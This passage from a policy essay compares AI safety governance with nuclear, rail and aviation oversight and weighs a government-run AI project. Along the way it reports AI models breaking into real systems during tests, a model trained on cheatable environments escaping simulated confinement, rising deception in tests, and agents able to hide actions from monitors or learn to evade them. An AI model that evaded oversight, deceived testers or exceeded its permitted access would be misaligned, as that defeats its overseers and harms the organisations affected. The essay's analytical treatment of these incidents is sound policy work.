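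| EU AI Act, enforced against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can fine the developer and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
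| Illinois's audit law | Independent audits | An auditor can expose a problem but cannot shut down a developer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | None in law, because the accord is voluntary |

The European Commission's power comes closest to the NRC's. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is less than half an hour of revenue at that pace. The Commission can also remove a model from a large market, which would cost the developer far more than most fines.

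But the European law mainly governs models that companies put on the market, while the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. Withdrawing a product from Europe would not stop a company in California from training a more dangerous model or using it internally. Unlike a reactor, which can do little harm before the NRC lets it start, an AI model can break into computers before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

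The decision to stop therefore rests mostly with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees them. Anthropic tells investors that it uses its own judgement to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that its judgement may be wrong (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

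The September incident at OpenAI shows why outside enforcement might help, since a company can break a safety rule it set for itself without breaking any law. In August the company had announced that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alarm within 30 minutes. When the model reached the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). If the alarm was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin.

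Both companies have invited outsiders to check their work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an independent review of OpenAI's July incident, and Anthropic planned one too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. One could have let AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

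These reviews resemble the nuclear industry's inspections of its own plants through INPO. But a regulator, the NRC, backed INPO, as at Peach Bottom, while METR and Redwood have no such backing. Their reviews are nevertheless more open than INPO's, because METR and Redwood have published some of their findings.

### No mature safety standard

An AI inspector with the NRC's powers would still need to know what to inspect. Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a pump is to fail and how several failures might lead to a meltdown, and the NRC can compare the resulting risk estimate with its benchmark for core damage. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a frontier AI model with much confidence.

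Anthropic's experience shows how far frontier AI is from meeting these conditions. In its later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its tests before release "did not warn us" how badly its models might behave, and it called the subject "unsettled science". It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour it missed, which will help with similar failures but may not catch different ones.

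Some researchers want AI companies to write safety cases like those of British railways and nuclear plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how this might work. A company would have to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its model is safe enough for a particular use. An inspector could then at least see which claims lack support. But Britain's experience is a reason not to rely on the document. Railtrack had a safety case before Hatfield, and British Energy's procedure for staff cuts looked acceptable on paper.

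One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that an inspector could usefully check the training environments used in reinforcement learning, which are artificial tasks with an automatic score. If the scoring is faulty, a model can learn to cheat. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other systems, more than the same model did before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models did.

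Anthropic ran this study itself and does not think that cheating explains everything that went wrong. But the study compared the model with the same model before training, so it is fairly strong evidence that faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour. The share of faulty environments could therefore serve as an early warning, as the condition of track can for derailments.

### Plenty of cash and very large commitments

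Anthropic does not look like ValuJet or the failing railroads of the 1960s. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, and that it took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. It reported an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, but it could cover a quarterly loss of that size for decades.

The danger is Anthropic's spending commitments, which totaled about $895 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it for computing. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion of that whatever happens. At the third quarter's rate, the total equals about 13 years of revenue and the fixed part about six. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so Anthropic's revenue could fall while these costs stayed the same.

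British Energy got into trouble this way when electricity prices collapsed. AI prices have already fallen much faster. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate that the price of processing text with AI dropped 97 percent from the end of 2024. So far, customers have increased their use so quickly that Anthropic's revenue has kept growing. If use stopped growing while prices kept falling, developers would be tempted to cut back on monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs.

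Less is public about OpenAI's finances because it has put off its own listing until at least 2027. On the available evidence, frontier AI meets the financial condition better than the others, but that may change.

### Development faster than the checks

AI companies have grown much faster than the airlines that expanded faster than their managers could handle. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". It froze all changes to them for about a month from April, and its checks flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings of real faults as false alarms and left the faults in place.

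The freeze is evidence that a fast-growing AI company can slow down without an order from a regulator, but it came late. In February Anthropic had already discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. The earliest of the break-ins disclosed in July dated from April, so the company was repairing its training while a different fault in its testing went unnoticed.

Frequent releases also leave little time to learn from experience. Airlines learned how long they could safely run an engine between overhauls by flying the same types for many years. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the old model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one will behave. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than the model before it. However, a developer can test a new model thousands of times before release, which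 nobody can do with a reactor.

### A gap between a developer and its testers

In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, as in the ValuJet and Hatfield crashes, a company had relied on another firm's work without checking it properly. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test systems connected. Anthropic acknowledges that the main gap in its security work in the spring was tests run by outside companies.

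Anthropic now asks its testers to verify before every test that the system is isolated, to tell the model exactly what it may do, and to monitor it throughout. These rules make each party's responsibilities much clearer. But they apply only to Anthropic's partners, and another developer could accept weaker ones. American railroads avoid this problem with common standards for the freight cars they exchange.

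### Nobody has an agreed way to count near misses

AI has no agreed equivalent of accidents per train-kilometre or emergency shutdowns per hour of operation. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as a precursor to an accident, and on whether to count precursors per task, per hour that agents work or per unit of text that models process.

Two incident rates from 2026 cannot be used to judge whether AI models became more or less safe, or which tests were riskier, because the test conditions and counting rules differed. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test sessions, or about 2 per 100,000. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models had acted outside their limits in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. The second rate is almost 4,000 times the first,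 but the institute had deliberately given its models internet access, and it counted any forbidden action, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

Even Anthropic's own rate is hard to interpret. It is based on only three events, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. The three events also share a cause, the mistaken internet connection, so they are not independent. And sessions with no possible route to the internet provide no evidence about what a model would do if it had one.

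The count also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents, since a break-in is much easier to miss than a reactor's emergency shutdown. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's report did not know that anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Its number may be larger because its agents behaved worse, or because it searched more thoroughly and defined incidents more broadly.

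Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and California began its own reporting scheme in January 2026. The OECD published a common format for describing AI incidents in 2025. These measures should make serious harm harder to conceal. But California's law mostly covers events that kill, injure or cause catastrophic damage, so a security breach that hurts nobody might not qualify.

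A better measure might be how many times per million hours of work a developer has to stop an agent for exceeding its permitted limits. The developer would need to keep the definition of a violation fixed, and someone outside the company would need to check the monitoring. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all its training and internal use of models with tools, so monitoring more of it would by itself raise the company's numbers.

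### Harm to outsiders

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In such a disaster, investors can lose no more than the value of their shares, apart from what they would suffer as members of the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra month of testing would cost a company $1 billion and remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100 trillion of harm. The public would gain $10 billion on average. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's reported valuation in October, its owners would avoid an average loss of only $150 million, so they would lose money by doing the extra testing.

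Anthropic has tried to change this calculation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Ordinary private owners in the model of Hart and colleagues have no such duty. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can also generally elect a majority of its board.

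The duty is hard to enforce, though, because under Delaware law shareholders can sue over it but the people who might be harmed cannot. Mowshowitz also thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, and that the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The structure probably makes it easier for managers to choose caution, but it cannot force them to.

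### How useful is the comparison with nuclear power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, regard nuclear power as a better comparison than nuclear weapons for AI accidents. Nuclear power never had an arms race, and fear of accidents led many countries to restrict it. The comparison is encouraging about what governments can do after a public alarm, but it fits AI companies less well because, unlike reactor owners, they compete mainly with each other. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals.

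The companies have still learned from each other's failures, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. OpenAI disclosed its failure in July, which led Anthropic to search its own records for the same fault and find the three break-ins.

Afina and Lewis (2023) reject the nuclear comparison in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They mainly object to using it for international control, which in the nuclear case depends heavily on tracking uranium and plutonium. Governments cannot track a trained model in the same way, because it is a file that people can copy. This objection matters less for lessons about how owners behave, but it limits what a regulator could achieve by shutting down one developer. A closed reactor stops running, whereas closing one AI company might delay a dangerous ability by only months. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind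 the best commercial ones, according to research that Yeni Şafak cites.

Inspection may also work differently for AI, because training can teach a model to evade a monitor if doing so earns a higher score, whereas checking a rail for cracks does not change the rail. Anthropic had to modify its monitoring of reinforcement learning for this reason. Someone inspecting an AI model therefore has to consider how the developer used each test during training, because a model that has learned to pass a test may still be dangerous outside it.

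## What does the evidence say about a government-run AI project?

The evidence gives little reason to expect an AI project to be safer merely because a government runs it. The best safety argument for a single government project is that it could stop American developers from racing each other. But the project could still race against China, under officials who want it to win. Its safety would depend a lot on whether a separate regulator could halt the work.

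Frontier AI began in private companies, so a government takeover would be the opposite of most ownership changes that researchers have studied. Uruguay's water supply and Britain's railway track did well after returning to public control, but neither involved a technology that changes every few months.

### What people have proposed

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Project* (2024), part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, makes the best-known case for a government-run AI project. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government roughly as Boeing does for the Pentagon.

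His safety argument is that AI companies have "all the usual commercial incentives", so competition could push all of them to rush. Solving a safety problem might require giving up part of America's lead over China, and the companies could do that only by coordinating. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for this, though he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

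In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work. They found the project's overall effect very unclear, but their best guess was that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

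OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and regards calls for it as a familiar reaction to powerful new technology. Some politicians want neither companies nor governments to build superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

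The Trump administration has considered owning part of the industry but has not proposed to run it. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that Trump promised to look into a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest ones, which they would pay in shares. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force, not a laboratory, and has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

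Other proposals concern control more than ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to make a state project safer but takes no position on whether one is desirable. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Kim's main precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), is a mixed one for safety because it had to shut down all its working reactors in 1985.

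| Proposal | Owner | Number of developers | Who could stop dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Perhaps still private, under government contract | One, after a merger | Government officials |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's design | Government control, perhaps through contracts | One | A board with legal powers, or the president |
| Sanders's tax | Up to half public | Unchanged | Company managers, with the public as a large shareholder |
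| Golden shares | Mostly private | Unchanged | The government, through its veto |

### Would removing profit remove the motive to cut corners?

A government has a better reason than investors to fear a disaster, because the victims would include its own citizens. A state project also wouldn't need to release a new model every few months to keep customers. If commercial pressure is the main danger, these are large advantages.

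But rivalry with other countries could replace it. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that the hope of national advantage would push governments to develop and deploy AI quickly. Forethought says that pausing might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even with a comfortable lead.

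This argument already influences policy. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order asking companies to submit new models for review 90 days before release. He cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him the order would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to Buntz. The order he signed in June asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before release, and submission is voluntary. Musk and Zuckerberg had commercial reasons to object, but officials running a state project would hear the same argument about China.

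State programmes have taken serious risks to meet deadlines. In January 1986 engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The presidential commission found that NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year had strained the whole programme. NASA had no shareholders, although its contractor had a commercial reason to please NASA, a valuable customer.

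Profit played an even smaller part in the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made material for nuclear weapons. A state authority ran the reactor, and pressure to produce material for a hydrogen bomb had reduced its safety margins. These two accidents show that deadlines can replace profit as a reason to take risks. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember such programmes for their disasters.

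### Would the state supervise itself better than it supervises companies?

A government project would make it easier for inspectors to see dangerous work early. The break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing, which no American regulator had the power to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board, created by Congress, with full access to the project's data centres, information and staff. The board would have to approve each major model before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used it internally and before it gained access to new systems. Any worried employee could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

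The US Navy is probably the best example of a state programme that supervises itself well. The NRC does not license its reactors, and the office that designs them also enforces their safety rules. By its own count, the Navy has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. From that record, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk of an accident is below about 0.04 percent per reactor per year. This is much stronger evidence of safety than a few years without a meltdown at the plants that American utilities sold.

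The Navy's success may be hard to copy. The office's director normally serves for eight years and is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, so it is clear who must fix a problem. The Navy has also been improving the same basic type of reactor since the 1950s, while an AI project would have to supervise a technology that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

Other government nuclear sites did worse. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating commercial reactors, but the government's weapons plants largely stayed outside its authority. In 1989 the FBI raided one of these plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. Britain's 1959 law on licensing nuclear sites similarly exempted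 the state authority that had run Windscale.

One part of a government can still discipline another if the law lets it stop the other's work, as the NRC did with TVA's reactors. Fines would be a poor substitute, since Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators fined public polluters less often than private ones. Congress created a safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but the Energy Department has to respond to the board's advice without having to follow it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore make the AI board's decisions binding.

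A regulator's legal powers may not be enough if the president wants the project to go faster. Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 raised doubts about how independent a regulator can remain. A state owner may also want fewer restrictions than a company does. Cassel writes in *Sam Altman wonders* that the Pentagon suggested it might use a 1950 law to force Anthropic to accept its terms for military contracts. Kalash warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* of similar conflicts when a government becomes a shareholder, customer and regulator at once, even if its stake is small.

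Secrecy would also make outside criticism harder. METR and Redwood Research have published weaknesses they found at OpenAI, which they might not be able to do at a classified project. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project.

### Would a merger end harmful competition?

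The strongest argument for a merger is that every separate developer is another chance for something to go terribly wrong. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent (these numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent*

A single project would then be safer unless its own risk was almost five times that of a typical company. It could also set one threshold for pausing, without the danger that a less careful American company would overtake it.

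The advantage shrinks if the companies have the same weaknesses. The similar break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that their risks are not independent. A merger would also spread any mistake in the project's safety methods to every American frontier developer.

Forethought points out that competition can also improve safety. Companies may examine rivals' systems for faults or publish safety research to look more responsible. For example, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. If everyone worked for one project, fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and the motive to expose its failures. Teams inside the project might still race each other.

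The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30 (these numbers are invented too). If merging the American companies and their computers cut the US time to 18 months, its lead would grow from 6 months to 12, which would give it more time to spend on safety. But if China responded with its own national effort and got there in 24 months, the lead would still be 6 months. Both countries would also reach the dangerous level six months earlier, with less safety research to rely on. Hadshar and Davidson think China would probably speed up.

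Mergers of nuclear operators offer only modest support for combining AI companies into a government-run project. Companies with more reactors ran them somewhat more reliably, but they mostly bought familiar kinds of plants, a few at a time. Combining several AI companies quickly would be more like Union Pacific's takeover of Southern Pacific, after which the railroad soon had three fatal accidents. Each AI company has its own software, monitoring and rules for what its models may do, so a hurried merger would force many employees to learn unfamiliar safety systems while development continued.

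### What could go wrong during a takeover?

Airport security is a useful precedent for a hurried nationalization. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government one year to replace private passenger screeners with federal employees. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired tens of thousands of people and met the deadline. But it put many of them to work before finishing their background checks, and later dismissed more than a thousand because of what the checks found.

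Congress let five airports keep private screeners under federal rules, which allows a comparison between private and federal screeners. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that the two groups performed about the same, or "equally poorly". The detailed test results were secret, so outsiders could not check how close the groups were. Still, the inspector general's finding suggests that who employed the screeners mattered less than how the government trained and supervised them.

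An AI project would have more trouble replacing people who left. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, where they would face constant monitoring and less freedom to quit. Some would probably refuse. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a US security clearance. The project could lose people who understood a model's weaknesses and run for months before anyone noticed, as British Energy did after it lost engineers.

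Better security is one of the best reasons to accept this drawback. A RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. Careful safety work at an American company would do little good if another country stole the model and used it carelessly. But the government could help several companies protect their models without merging the companies. Forethought also warns that a single project might attract more serious attacks.

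A takeover could also leave it unclear who is responsible for safety. The government would probably work through contracts, so an agency might set the rules while one company trained the models and another ran the computers. Each might assume that another had checked the internet connection, which is roughly how Anthropic's models reached outside systems in 2026. State ownership did not prevent this kind of problem at Dounreay, where the operator depended on contractors it lacked the expertise to supervise.

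The prospect of a government takeover could weaken safety before the takeover happened, because a company that expected to lose its business without fair compensation would have less reason to pay for safety work that takes years to finish. The owner of a power plant that is due to close similarly has less reason to replace old equipment. Early planning would help. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would need a couple of years to prepare officials, improve security and build a working organization.

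The government should set up the independent regulator before the project begins. Britain enlarged its Railway Inspectorate before selling the railway, but still needed more inspectors after the industry was divided. An AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the project. If the project hired most of them first, the regulator might have legal powers but too few people who could recognize a dangerous model.

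### Which findings favour a state project?

| Finding | What it implies for a state project | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies fear losing their lead if they pause | Favours one project over several unregulated companies | Moderate; mostly the companies' own statements |
| Investors bear little of the cost of a huge disaster | Favours public control, if officials take the risk seriously | Strong in theory, untested for AI |
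| Deadlines led state programmes to take risks | Counts against expecting more care without profit | Moderate; drawn from known failures |
| Regulators fined public polluters less often | Counts against relying on fines | Moderate |
| Rushed mergers and staff losses weakened safety | Counts against a hurried takeover | Fairly weak; mostly individual cases |
| Larger reactor fleets ran more reliably | Depends on how similar the merged operations are | Fairly weak for AI |
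| The NRC kept TVA's reactors shut | Depends on an independent regulator with the power to stop work | Moderate |
| The Navy ran reactors without an accident | Depends on stable leadership and clear responsibility | Strong for the Navy, weak for AI |

Most safeguards that would make a state project safer do not require state ownership. Forethought suggests that several companies could continue to build models while a central body approved the training of any much more capable one. That body could then stop dangerous work without a merger or a mass transfer of staff. The companies have also asked for an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate on safety. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls that request dubious and prefers September's White House accord, under which developers agreed to admit outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so the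 evaluators cannot make a company stop.

A state project therefore looks most attractive if Congress cannot or will not regulate private developers. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single project, but accept that they could be wrong if regulation fails to control the race between companies. But they observe that a good state project and good regulation both depend on a competent US government. A government that could not write and enforce safety rules for a few companies would probably struggle to do so for its own project.
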